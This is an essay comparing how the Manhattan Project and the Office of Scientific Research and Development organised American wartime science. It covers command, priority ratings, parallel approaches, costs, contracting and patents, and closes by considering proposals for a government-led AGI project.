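# Organising secret, high-stakes science: what the American wartime research effort teaches

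## How the United States organised science for war, 1939–1945

The Manhattan Project was the United States Army programme that built the first atomic bombs. It ran from 1942 to 1946, almost entirely in secret, and cost about two billion dollars. It grew out of a broader mobilisation of American science that began in June 1940, a year and a half before the country went to war. Civilian scientists led that mobilisation, and from 1941 they ran it through the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid universities and companies to work on radar, rockets, penicillin, malaria drugs and dozens of other problems. The OSRD was also responsible for research on atomic fission until the Army took it over.

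The Army's part of the story is much better known. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, complained in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) that almost every week somebody called for a new Manhattan Project, to fight cancer or develop solar power, for example. The economists Gross and Sampat, in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022), think OSRD is sometimes the better comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the bomb as a reference case for artificial intelligence and other technologies that might reshape human affairs. But in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), he warns against treating it as an exact guide, because those technologies are not weapons and the world is not on the brink of total war.

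### The physics

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element that behave alike chemically but differ in weight. More than 99 per cent is uranium-238, and about one part in 140 is the lighter uranium-235.

In December 1938 the radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles of the atomic nucleus, and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee from the Nazis living in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy. Frisch named the process fission. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought the news to New York on 16 January 1939. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's short official history, reports that he and the Italian physicist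 Enrico Fermi presented it at a conference in Washington ten days later.

A splitting uranium nucleus also releases neutrons, usually two. If on average more than one of these splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows exponentially in a chain reaction. If each fission caused exactly two more, about eighty doublings would be enough to go from splitting one nucleus to splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in Britain, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one, and kept it quiet because he saw its military use. After January 1939 the idea was easy to find. Ord counts three independent discoveries within about a week, and by April a French team had published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons.

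A bomb needs a faster chain reaction than a reactor does. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 most readily, so a reactor (then called a "pile") surrounds natural uranium with a moderator such as graphite, which slows the neutrons, and the reaction produces steady heat. In a bomb, a slow reaction would blow the metal apart before much of it had split. A bomb therefore has to use fast neutrons, which requires fairly pure uranium-235 in more than a critical mass, the smallest amount that will keep the reaction going.

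Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. The isotopes are chemically identical, so chemical methods cannot separate them, and their weights differ by little more than one per cent. Physicists had several ideas for exploiting that difference. A magnetic field bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, and a gas containing the lighter isotope seeps a little faster through a porous barrier. A spinning cylinder, or a column hot on one side and cold on the other, will also separate the two. All of these methods worked in theory, but in 1940 a single laboratory instrument of the magnetic kind would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram.

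Plutonium offered a way to avoid separating uranium isotopes. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron in a reactor, it turns in two steps into plutonium, element 94, which does not occur in useful amounts in nature. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified plutonium in February 1941 and had shown by May that its isotope plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium around it.

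Uranium-235 and plutonium needed different bomb designs. With uranium-235, an explosive charge can simply fire one piece into another down a gun barrel. Plutonium from a reactor also contains plutonium-240, which starts the reaction too early, so a gun-type bomb would fizzle. The solution was implosion, which was exceptionally hard to achieve. Shaped explosives placed all round a ball of plutonium squeeze it inwards much faster than a gun could bring two pieces together.

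### From Szilard's letter to Bush's agencies

Szilard and his fellow Hungarians Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In August 1939 Szilard helped Albert Einstein draft a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of the president, put the case to Roosevelt on 11 October and again over breakfast the next day. Roosevelt then appointed a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards.

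The Advisory Committee on Uranium met on 21 October 1939. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the Army's 1945 public account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth, notes that the committee's first report to Roosevelt named both atomic power and an atomic bomb as possibilities. Its members asked for four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The first government money, in February 1940, was $6,000, and private foundations continued to pay for most of the work in university laboratories. The government's caution was understandable, since even Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939.

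Vannevar Bush, an engineer with no particular interest in uranium, changed the scale of the research effort. He had been a dean and vice president at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and was now president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, which financed scientific research. He thought that America would enter the war and that its armed forces were badly behind. On 12 June 1940, with France about to fall, he took Roosevelt a proposal for a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). Roosevelt approved it in less than ten minutes.

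The NDRC began with eight members, among them James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. At their first meeting, on 2 July, they decided to contract research out to universities and firms rather than do it themselves. Gross and Sampat call this a radical move for its time, because the federal government then paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. The NDRC took over the Uranium Committee and removed that committee's military members. Bush also barred foreign-born scientists from membership and stopped the publication of papers on uranium.

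Within a year the NDRC had awarded more than 200 contracts, but its remit covered only research, not engineering and development, and excluded military medicine. Roosevelt created OSRD by executive order on 28 June 1941 to fill these gaps. Bush became its director and reported to the president. Conant took over the NDRC, which became a branch of OSRD alongside a new Committee on Medical Research. Spending rose from $6.2 million in the first fiscal year to $142.5 million in the third. OSRD itself had only 1,500 people at its peak, while a single contractor, the MIT laboratory that developed radar, employed over 4,000.

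### The British report and the decision to build

Uranium research, meanwhile, was making little progress. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences to review it, and in May 1941 a panel under the Chicago physicist Arthur Compton told him that a bomb could not come before 1945. The panel discussed only bombs that used slow neutrons, which would not work. A second review in July offered no prospect of immediate applications either.

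Days later Bush and Conant received a draft from the MAUD Committee, a British group that had followed up calculations by Frisch and another refugee, Rudolf Peierls. It concluded that a fast-neutron reaction in about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the weapon, and that it could be ready in roughly two years. The draft gave the Americans a design with specific figures from people they trusted. It changed the course of the American effort, though only after some delay in reaching the scientists who could use it.

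Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 and got permission to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production. Compton's panel, consulted a third time and now given specific technical questions, estimated the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms and the cost of separating enough uranium-235 at $50–100 million. On 6 December, Smyth records, Conant told the uranium section of OSRD, by then known as S-1, that the effort would be "all out". The Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. On 19 January 1942, Roosevelt returned Bush's report with his written approval and advised Bush to keep the document in his own safe.

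Gosling and Ord use different measures of when the bomb project began. Gosling holds that no single decision created it and that the essential pieces were in place by January 1942. Ord dates serious commitment from September 1942. Authority for the project and belief in it existed early in 1942, but very little money had been spent. Ord puts all spending from the Uranium Committee's founding to the autumn of 1942 at $15 million, less than a hundredth of what was spent over the next three years.

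### The Army takes over

On 23 May 1942 the leaders of S-1 met to choose among four ways of making bomb material: gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge, the electromagnetic method and the plutonium pile. They could not decide which was best, so they recommended moving all four towards production at once. The whole programme made a habit of such parallel approaches, paying for several rival routes to one goal before knowing which would work. This also required factories, and according to the Nuclear Museum's account of the committee, Bush and Conant saw that S-1 lacked the resources for construction on that scale.

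Bush negotiated a handover to the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps took about 60 per cent of the proposed 1943 budget, and S-1 kept university research and pilot plants. On 13 August Colonel James Marshall set up the Manhattan Engineer District, first based in New York. He was cautious and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. On 17 September the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had directed the building of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves had moved to buy the land and won the project a higher priority for scarce materials.

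In November Groves and his advisers dropped the centrifuge, whose test models kept breaking apart from vibration, and decided to take the other three methods to full scale without building pilot plants. The chemical company DuPont, which Groves was trying to recruit to build the plutonium works, thought mass production by 1945 possible but unlikely. On 2 December Fermi's pile of graphite and uranium, in a racket court under a Chicago sports stand, sustained the first man-made chain reaction, at a power of half a watt. The day before, Groves had told DuPont to begin design and construction. Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December.

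### What each place did

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, under Compton, worked out the physics of piles and the chemistry of plutonium. Its scientists designed the water-cooled pile that DuPont adopted, after some resistance, in place of its own helium-cooled plan. Once construction began elsewhere, they served mostly as DuPont's consultants and resented it.

Oak Ridge enriched uranium on 59,000 acres of Tennessee farmland that some 3,000 people had to leave within weeks. The site had three enrichment plants and a trial pile for plutonium. The magnets in the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, were so large, and copper so short, that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind them. The plant's first unit failed in late 1943 when tanks leaked and coils shorted, and Groves shut it down and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The gaseous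 diffusion plant, K-25, went up before anybody could make a satisfactory barrier for it. In 1944 Groves added a thermal diffusion plant, S-50, using a process that the Navy had developed on its own after the Uranium Committee had passed it over. No single method delivered what its backers had hoped, and the engineers eventually ran the plants in series, with the output of one feeding the next.

Hanford, on nearly half a million acres beside the Columbia River in Washington State, made plutonium. DuPont built and ran it for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The design for each reactor called for 200 tons of uranium, 1,200 tons of graphite and 75,000 gallons of cooling water a minute. Workers extracted the plutonium by remote control from behind thick concrete, because the spent uranium was too radioactive to approach.

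Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs. Its director was J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley who had led a summer study of bomb theory in 1942. *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones, 1985), describes physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers arriving in early 1943 for what they believed was a desperate race with Germany.

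Manhattan Project scientists tested a plutonium implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a trial code-named Trinity. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped a uranium gun bomb, a type nobody had tested, on Hiroshima. A second plutonium bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki on 9 August. The two bombings killed many tens of thousands of people, most of them civilians, and Japan announced its surrender within a week of the second.

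It took longer to settle who should own the atomic programme in peacetime. According to Wellerstein, Congress almost immediately rejected the wartime planners' first bill as too insulated and too military, and the plants declined while the argument continued. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Army in January 1947.

### The scale of it

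| Measure | Figure | Source and scope |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the bomb to August 1945 | $1.83 billion | Ord; includes $76 million for adapting bombers and training crews |
| Peak spending | about 0.4% of GDP, in 1944 | Ord |
| Peak workforce | about 125,000, in June 1944 | Ord; contractors' employees, without several thousand soldiers |
| Oak Ridge's share of cost | about 60% | Ord |
| Hanford's share | about 20% | Ord |
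| Los Alamos's share | about 4% | Ord |
| OSRD's spending, all fields, to mid-1946 | $536 million | Gross and Sampat; over 2,500 contracts |

The cost figures come largely from one source, *The New World* (1962), the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, reprinted their site accounts in *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which gives a total of $1.89 billion to the end of December 1945. Oak Ridge took 63 per cent, Hanford 21 and Los Alamos 4. Ord's shares are slightly lower because he adds the Air Force's costs to the total. Because these figures largely share a source, their agreement is not independent confirmation. A bibliographical note from The President and the Bomb, *Hewlett and Anderson 1962*, cautions that Hewlett worked from classified files and that Commission officials could alter his text. Gosling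 gives a higher figure, about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, but the itemised accounts are the better guide, and they do not reach that sum even four months later.

By any of these counts, the project cost far more than the estimate Bush gave Roosevelt in December 1942, which was $400 million according to Wellerstein and $500 million according to Gosling. Yet the whole cost equalled about nine days of American war spending, and the Army spent three times as much on tanks. Two thirds of the money went on construction. All scientific work, including Los Alamos, took 8 per cent, which is why Wellerstein calls the bomb less a scientific endeavour than a collaboration of soldiers, officials, contractors and academics. Ord accepts the numbers but points out that a budget understates the part played by insight, since scientists cost little to hire but were nearly impossible to replace.

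OSRD spent less than a third as much, on a far wider range of problems. Both totals include the early atomic contracts.

People draw different lessons from these years. Some favour a single authority, such as Groves, with first claim on money, labour and materials. Others think OSRD is the better model, with civilian scientists choosing the problems and spreading the work over many contracts. Admirers of Los Alamos hold that a laboratory solves hard problems fastest when its own scientists run it and talk freely inside it. Defenders of strict secrecy argue that it kept dangerous knowledge from enemies and spared the project political delay. Their critics answer that it also shut out Congress, the public and most of the scientists, and so removed the checks on a very small group of men.

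## The case for one authority with top priority

By September 1942 the United States had been studying atomic bombs for almost three years but had not begun building a production plant. Thirty-four months later it had a working bomb. People who favour a single authority point out that in that September one officer, Leslie Groves, got the money, first claim on scarce materials and the power to decide, and that he kept all of them until the end of the war. They argue that scientists in several countries had most of the necessary physics but lacked somebody who could commit a large part of a nation's industry to the problem without waiting for anybody's agreement.

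Groves thought much the same. In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he credited the project's success to a clear objective, a specific task for each part of the organisation, unquestioned direction at every level, the use of existing firms and agencies, and the full backing of the government. He cared a great deal about matching authority to responsibility. At first he was responsible only for building and running the plants, while OSRD kept much of the research. He and Vannevar Bush soon concluded that this division would cause serious delays, so the Army took over OSRD's atomic research, "thus uniting authority with responsibility" (memoir extract in Isegoria's 2025 blog post *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his*).

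Groves's orders of 17 September 1942 gave him "complete charge of the entire project", including its organisation, construction, operation and security. They support his memoir's account of how much authority he had, though we should expect a commander's memoir to credit command. According to his biographer, Robert S. Norris, Groves later came to control research and weapon design, ran a counter-intelligence service with a foreign branch, and by 1945 was in effect the operational commander of the bomber unit that would drop the weapons.

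### The committee, the ratings and the firms

On 23 September 1942 officials met in the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, to decide who would supervise Groves. Some wanted a committee of seven or nine. Groves insisted on three, arguing that he could keep three people informed and get quick advice from them, while a larger body would slow him down. He calls three the ideal number in the memoir, which IndustryWeek's *Timeless Lessons from the Manhattan Project* (2015) recommends to managers. Groves prevailed, and the Military Policy Committee consisted of Bush (with James Conant as his alternate), one general and one admiral. As Gosling notes, a Top Policy Group of senior officials kept broad authority over policy, and Bush hoped the new structure would give scientists better access to decisions.

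Roosevelt had authority over both bodies but seems to have left them alone. Asked in a later interview how closely the president had followed the work, Groves said he did not know whether Roosevelt had ever inquired (Voices of the Manhattan Project, *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*). Bush saw the president from time to time and kept him posted.

Authority over the project was of little use without pumps, copper and steel. The War Production Board, which controlled American industrial output, made manufacturers fill orders according to priority ratings, and a project with a low rating could wait a long time. The bomb project had both the top rating, AAA, and the one below it, AA-1, for different purposes, though writers disagree about which one it had. According to the Manhattan District's official history (1947), the project as a whole started at AA-3 in July 1942, rose to AA-2X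 in March 1943 and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. Officials kept the general rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. But from 26 September 1942 the District could also put AAA on any individual order that needed it.

Groves recalled that Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, refused to grant him this power until he threatened to recommend that the president abandon the project because the Board would not cooperate. Conant, in an interview held by the Nuclear Museum, called the AAA rating one of the project's turning points. The Manhattan District historians went further and wrote that the project could not have succeeded without its priority. They were hardly neutral, but they could point to hundreds of special directives in which the Board moved District orders up or held their place in the queue. From June 1943 the District could also rate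 its own purchases of machine tools without the Board's usual prior review.

Private firms did most of the construction and ran nearly all of the plants. Stone and Webster, a Boston engineering company, designed and built the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, operated it. Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant. DuPont built and ran Hanford. Gosling compares the District to a large construction company that bought sites, let contracts and hired subcontractors.

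Groves was well prepared for this part of the job. Before September 1942 he had been deputy chief of all Army construction in the United States. At its peak that July, Army construction employed a million men and spent $720 million in a month. Norris argues that this work taught Groves how wartime Washington allocated labour and materials, and introduced him to the executives and engineers he would soon need.

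### Building before the science was settled

On 5 October 1942 Groves met the scientists at the University of Chicago and asked how accurately they could estimate the amount of material needed for a bomb. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 per cent, but they said within a factor of ten. If they estimated a hundred pounds of plutonium, the true figure might be ten pounds or a thousand. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready to serve between ten and a thousand guests.

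Groves decided to design and build the plants on what he called "the most meager laboratory data", without waiting for a better number as an ordinary project would have. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how this changed the usual order of work, in which engineers finish the research, then build a pilot plant, then build the full-sized one. At Hanford, DuPont designed the factory and invented its components while research continued and the pilot plant at Oak Ridge was unfinished. When construction began, the Chicago laboratory was studying twelve ways of separating plutonium from spent uranium.

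Overlapping the stages saves time, but the research may show that the half-built factory is the wrong one. Groves accepted that risk as a matter of policy, and wrote that "we assumed success long before there was any real basis for the assumption". A single authority has a clear advantage here, because a finance committee that is responsible for the money but not the schedule will want proof before it pays for construction. Groves was responsible for both, so he could decide that losing a year would be worse than wasting a factory.

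### Parallel approaches

The other protection against ignorance was to pay for several methods at once. In May 1942, four months before Groves arrived, Conant wrote to Bush that five ways of separating uranium looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays might put one six months or a year behind another. Dropping any of them at that stage, he wrote, might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Groves made the same argument that October, saying that if one method was good and another promising, the Army should build both.

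Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are four routes to enriched uranium, each with a 40 per cent chance of working, and that whether one works doesn't affect the others. The chance that all four fail is 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. Pursuing all four therefore gives about an 87 per cent chance that at least one works.

Trying all four routes at once means paying for all four. A manager who tried them one at a time, and stopped at the first success, would have the same 87 per cent chance of success and would pay for only 2.2 routes on average (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216). The extra money saves time, because four attempts in a row could take four times as long.

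The 87 per cent also depends on the routes being independent, and real routes share some causes of failure. Every enrichment plant needs uranium ore, and all of them would be too small if a bomb took ten times as much uranium-235 as the physicists expected. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a shared failure that ruins every route. Each route must then have a 50 per cent chance of working without the shared failure to keep its overall chance at 40 per cent. The chance that at least one of the four works is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or 75 per cent. Adding more routes cannot raise it above 80 per cent.

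| Routes pursued at once | Independent routes | 20% chance of a shared failure | 40% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% | 58% |
| 4 | 87% | 75% | 59% |

Each extra route also adds less than the one before. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, found in the 1950s that the benefit of adding routes falls quickly after the third or fourth.

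The problems with the two bomb materials were fairly independent. Uranium-235 was comparatively well understood but extremely hard to separate, while plutonium was easy to separate but almost unknown. The enrichment plants had more in common, since all of them had to separate uranium isotopes using the same tiny difference in weight.

Los Alamos applied the same policy to the design of the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer put most of the early effort into a gun-type plutonium bomb, because a gun that worked with plutonium would need only small changes to work with uranium. He also had a small group study implosion as a back-up. In April 1944 the first plutonium made in a reactor arrived from Oak Ridge. Its nuclei split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples made in a cyclotron, and by July it was clear that a plutonium gun would never work. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory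 around implosion in two weeks, but he told Groves that for the next month the gun work must remain recoverable, with no essential people or equipment lost, in case the measurements were wrong.

The uranium work was also in trouble. By the spring of 1944, none of the enrichment methods had produced uranium pure enough for a bomb, so the project could not use the design it had for a uranium weapon. It still had no usable design for a plutonium weapon.

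Lenfle thinks we can learn more from how the managers got out of this crisis than from their original plan. Earlier writers had treated parallel work as a contest, in which managers start several routes and later pick the winner. In 1944 the managers also moved people from the gun design to implosion, linked the enrichment plants together, and brought in thermal diffusion, a method they had previously rejected. Groves gave the engineering firm H. K. Ferguson ninety days to build twenty-one copies of a small Navy thermal diffusion plant. Lenfle concludes that moves like these require a powerful management with a view of the whole project.

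Little of this resembles modern project management. In *Lost Roots*, Lenfle and Loch contrast the bomb project and the first ballistic missile programmes with the method textbooks now teach, in which managers fix the goal and design at the start and then approve each phase in turn. They trace that method to Department of Defense reforms in the 1960s. They argue that the early projects succeeded by combining parallel trials with trial and error. *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020), a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes their report that experienced managers react with distaste to the real story. The post uses their work to defend overlapping military projects in artificial intelligence and hypersonic weapons against officials who want to merge them.

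This research shows how the method can work, but it gives little evidence of how often it does. Lenfle studied one project, and chose it partly because it was a famous success. Parallel work may not need a single boss, either. The RAND economists who first used the bomb project as an example were criticising the Air Force for centralising its research too much. They thought a central planner would settle on one design too early. Lenfle would reply that somebody still has to notice when two rival routes fit together, and have the power to act on it. Each point seems partly right to me, because central control makes it easier to move people and money between routes, but also easier to close a route for good.

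### What it cost

When Groves took the job, nobody expected the project to cost as much as $100 million. He recalled that this was less than his construction office spent in a normal week (quoted in Isegoria, *It was much less than our total over-all spending in a normal*, 2025). Three months later, Bush estimated $400 million, which he called "a serious figure", but the final bill was about five times that.

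Bush could hardly have made a better forecast, because the scientists were still unsure by a factor of ten how much material was needed. But much of the increase came from pursuing several approaches in parallel. By Ord's figures, the electromagnetic plant took 25 per cent of the budget and the gaseous diffusion plant 27 per cent, so each cost more than Bush had quoted for the entire project. The uranium-235 side of the project cost about three times as much as the plutonium side and produced fewer bombs.

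With hindsight, plutonium alone would have been much cheaper. Nobody could have known that in 1942, and in July 1944 plutonium looked like the route that had failed. The first bombs of the two types were ready within three days of each other. The overrun met very little resistance because, as Wellerstein points out, secrecy hid it from almost everybody who might have objected.

### How much was owed to command?

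Norris calls Groves indispensable, arguing that without him the project would certainly have taken longer and might have failed. Groves kept making correct technical decisions for three years, which suggests more than luck. OSTI's *Leslie R. Groves* quotes Kenneth Nichols, who disliked serving under Groves but credited him with "the guts to make timely, difficult decisions". Edward Teller recalled the British physicist James Chadwick telling him in 1949 that the project would never have succeeded without Groves. That story is second-hand, and this version comes from a summary of Teller's account on Book Summaries, an unsigned website.

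Norris's argument from repeated success is weaker than it looks, because Groves pursued parallel approaches and didn't have to pick the right one in advance. He funded three enrichment methods, two materials and two bomb designs, so there was a good chance that at least one of each would work. He also didn't originate the policy, which Conant and the other civilian leaders had recommended before he arrived.

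When Groves did narrow the range of methods, the results were mixed. He and his advisers dropped the centrifuge in November 1942. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made it work with fairly minor changes, and it became about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams had committed too early to one basic design. Thermal diffusion was available in 1944 only because the Navy had kept developing it outside Groves's control.

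The best evidence for command comes from the summer of 1942. Colonel James Marshall hesitated over the Tennessee site and worked with a middling priority rating, and Groves settled both matters within days of replacing him. Both men had the Corps of Engineers behind them and presidential approval, which makes the comparison unusually clean, though imperfect because Groves also arrived with broader orders. It suggests that a decisive commander saved months, but it cannot show that a less decisive one would have failed.

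The effect of money is harder to separate from the effect of command. Ord treats the war as something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers attempted a bomb. Germany and Britain gave the work moderate political support in 1939 and 1940. Japan had about a hundred researchers, and the Soviet programme had about twenty scientists in 1943. None of the four spent close to what the United States did. The United States made slow progress for three years under a badly run committee with few resources before it committed serious money. But the large budget and the capable managers arrived together. No country gave a weak manager two billion dollars, so we cannot tell from the comparison what a weak manager would have done with it.

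The project also relied on skills that industry already had. The physicists' design for the Hanford reactors called for about 1,500 tubes of uranium. DuPont's engineers, who were used to problems in new plants, insisted on room for about 500 more, and some of the scientists complained about the delay. In September 1944 the first reactor started up and then shut itself down within hours, because xenon-135, a product of fission, was absorbing its neutrons. Loading the extra tubes with uranium overcame the effect. The engineers' caution came from experience, and no general could have supplied it by giving orders. Stanley Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, likewise treats the scientists' work as one of many critical components.

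Groves's authority probably mattered most for turning money and industrial skill into factories quickly. This is a smaller claim than Norris's, but speed was important because the war ended about a month after the first test. A delay of a few months could have meant that the bomb was never used.

### Proposals for a single AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known modern version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. He predicts that the American government will be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across intellectual work, by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, reasoning that officials will not leave the technology to a start-up once they grasp how powerful it is.

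He also thinks they would be right. In his view, private laboratories cannot protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from Chinese spies, and a technology of such military importance needs a proper chain of command. He expects the state to share the work. It might work with AI laboratories and cloud-computing companies through defence contracts or a joint venture, while the core researchers moved to a secure site.

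In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It proposed long-term contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for a DX rating, the highest priority for defence orders today, for items that AI developers need. A DX rating puts an order ahead of a supplier's other orders, roughly as an AAA rating did in 1942. President Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to science, also compared the effort to the Manhattan Project.

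The Commission recommended the kind of priority and contracts Groves had, but not a single director with power over every developer, and it did not say who would choose between rival technical routes. Aschenbrenner comes closer to the wartime model because he wants a chain of command as well as money. Both assume a race with China in which time is scarcer than money, and critics doubt that AI is enough like the bomb for the comparison to hold. Groves's methods were expensive ways to save time, so they have much less to offer anyone who thinks AI development is already going too fast.

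## The case for civilian scientists and many contracts

Most of the scientists whom the United States mobilised for the war worked for universities and companies on contracts from OSRD, not under Groves. The men who ran OSRD came to think its methods deserved copying. Vannevar Bush called it "a richly suggestive guide for other undertakings". James Conant and Irvin Stewart, OSRD's executive secretary, described those methods in print after the war. They thought civilian scientists should choose the problems together with the officers who would use the results, and the government should pay outside laboratories to solve them.

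Gross and Sampat make the modern case, arguing that the bomb project had one product and one customer, while OSRD worked on dozens of urgent problems at once for several armed services. A single commander can push one product through to the end, but he cannot know enough about malaria, microwaves and rockets to pick the promising ideas in each. Bush recalled that most of the worthwhile programmes began "at grass roots", where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. Bush and his colleagues were describing their own work, and their accounts may, Gross and Sampat warn, reflect what they wanted from post-war science policy.

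### From an idea to a field trial

Suppose that in 1942 a naval officer told the NDRC that a rocket misfired in the cold. Under OSRD's procedure, the civilian experts in the relevant section would discuss the problem and draft a proposal with a plan of work, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The idea for a project could also come from the scientists themselves or from an Allied government.

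The section could look for a contractor in a register that people at OSRD called "the Bible". The NDRC began compiling it in the summer of 1940 by asking universities about their equipment, researchers and current projects, and surveyed industry after Pearl Harbor. The NDRC preferred laboratories that would need the fewest new people and buildings, and put speed and quality ahead of cost or a fair spread of money around the country.

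The committee voted on proposals at a weekly meeting and passed them to Bush, who made the final decision. He could also approve an urgent request on the spot. A review could take less than a week, and OSRD then sent a letter of intent so that the laboratory could begin. Stewart wrote that contractors almost always started weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. The contract ran for perhaps six months, on the informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. This gave OSRD a regular chance to stop a failing project without supervising it day to day.

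A military liaison officer followed the work from the start. When a device was ready for testing, OSRD's Engineering and Transition Office looked for a manufacturer to make enough units for a field trial, which might mean one radar set or thousands of rockets. OSRD learned to send scientists to these trials, because soldiers testing an unfamiliar device on their own sometimes misused it or drew the wrong conclusion.

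The Committee on Medical Research mostly waited for laboratories to propose work, then sent the proposals to more than thirty expert committees of the National Research Council, which gave each proposal a letter grade. It usually funded what they recommended. This kind of peer review is now routine, but nobody had used it on such a scale in medicine before.

### The terms of the contract

A physicist cannot promise a discovery by a certain day the way a supplier can promise boots, so OSRD used a loosely worded performance clause in its contracts. The contractor agreed to investigate a given problem and report its findings by a fixed date, and OSRD left the method to the contractor. Bush called this "giving a man his head". He thought a funder could agree a clear objective with a scientist and still leave him free to decide how to reach it.

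OSRD also paid overhead, a contribution to a laboratory's general costs, such as administration and buildings, that can't be assigned to a single project. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) gives the rates as 50 per cent for universities and 100 per cent for firms. OSRD made these terms generous on purpose because it was asking institutions to lend their best people. By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, its research had already involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists.

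Patents caused more trouble. In its first contracts the NDRC kept the sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it, on the principle that the public should own what it had paid for. Several firms refused to sign. As Stewart explained their position, the NDRC wanted them to take their best men off company work and put them, at cost, on problems the government had chosen. Many of those problems were close to research on which the firms had already spent years and a good deal of their own money. If a firm used government money to make a small improvement to an existing product, it might be unable to use the improvement in its own business, while the government licensed it to a competitor.

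After long negotiations, the NDRC wrote a second, longer clause. People called it the "long form" and the original the "short form".

| | Short form | Long form |
|---|---|---|
| Who had first claim on a patent | The government | The contractor |
| What the other side received | Whatever rights the government chose to grant | A permanent, royalty-free licence for the government, for defence uses only |
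| If the contractor chose not to file | The decision was the government's anyway | The government could file, and the contractor kept a free, non-exclusive licence |
| Where OSRD used it | Radar, rockets, submarine detection, most medicine | Many contracts with private firms |

OSRD kept the short form mainly for work in which the government had supplied much of the equipment, staff or training. The early fission contracts used the long form. Once a bomb looked possible, Roosevelt told Bush to secure government ownership, and every fission contractor agreed to switch to the short form.

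The drawback of the long form was that taxpayers paid for inventions that private companies then owned. The NDRC wanted a free licence for all government purposes but failed to get it. Senator Harley Kilgore was among those who objected to private patents on publicly funded work. Bush accepted the terms because he needed the firms' engineers at once and had little to bargain with, since the firms already had plenty of work of their own.

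### Radar, the proximity fuze and penicillin

OSRD put most of its radar work in one place, the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, so the phrase "many contracts" describes that work poorly. The laboratory's name was chosen to disguise its purpose. In the autumn of 1940, a British mission under Sir Henry Tizard had brought America the cavity magnetron, which generated the very short radio waves needed for compact, accurate radar. The laboratory opened with about twenty scientists on 10 November, months before MIT had a final contract. By January they were testing radar sets on the university's roofs, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its aircraft.

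When the staff had grown into the thousands, somebody suggested dividing the work among several universities. The NDRC refused, because the parts of a radar system depended on one another and distance would make coordination and security harder. But research on jamming enemy radar had different aims and security requirements, so the NDRC moved it to a separate laboratory at Harvard, which grew to about 800 people.

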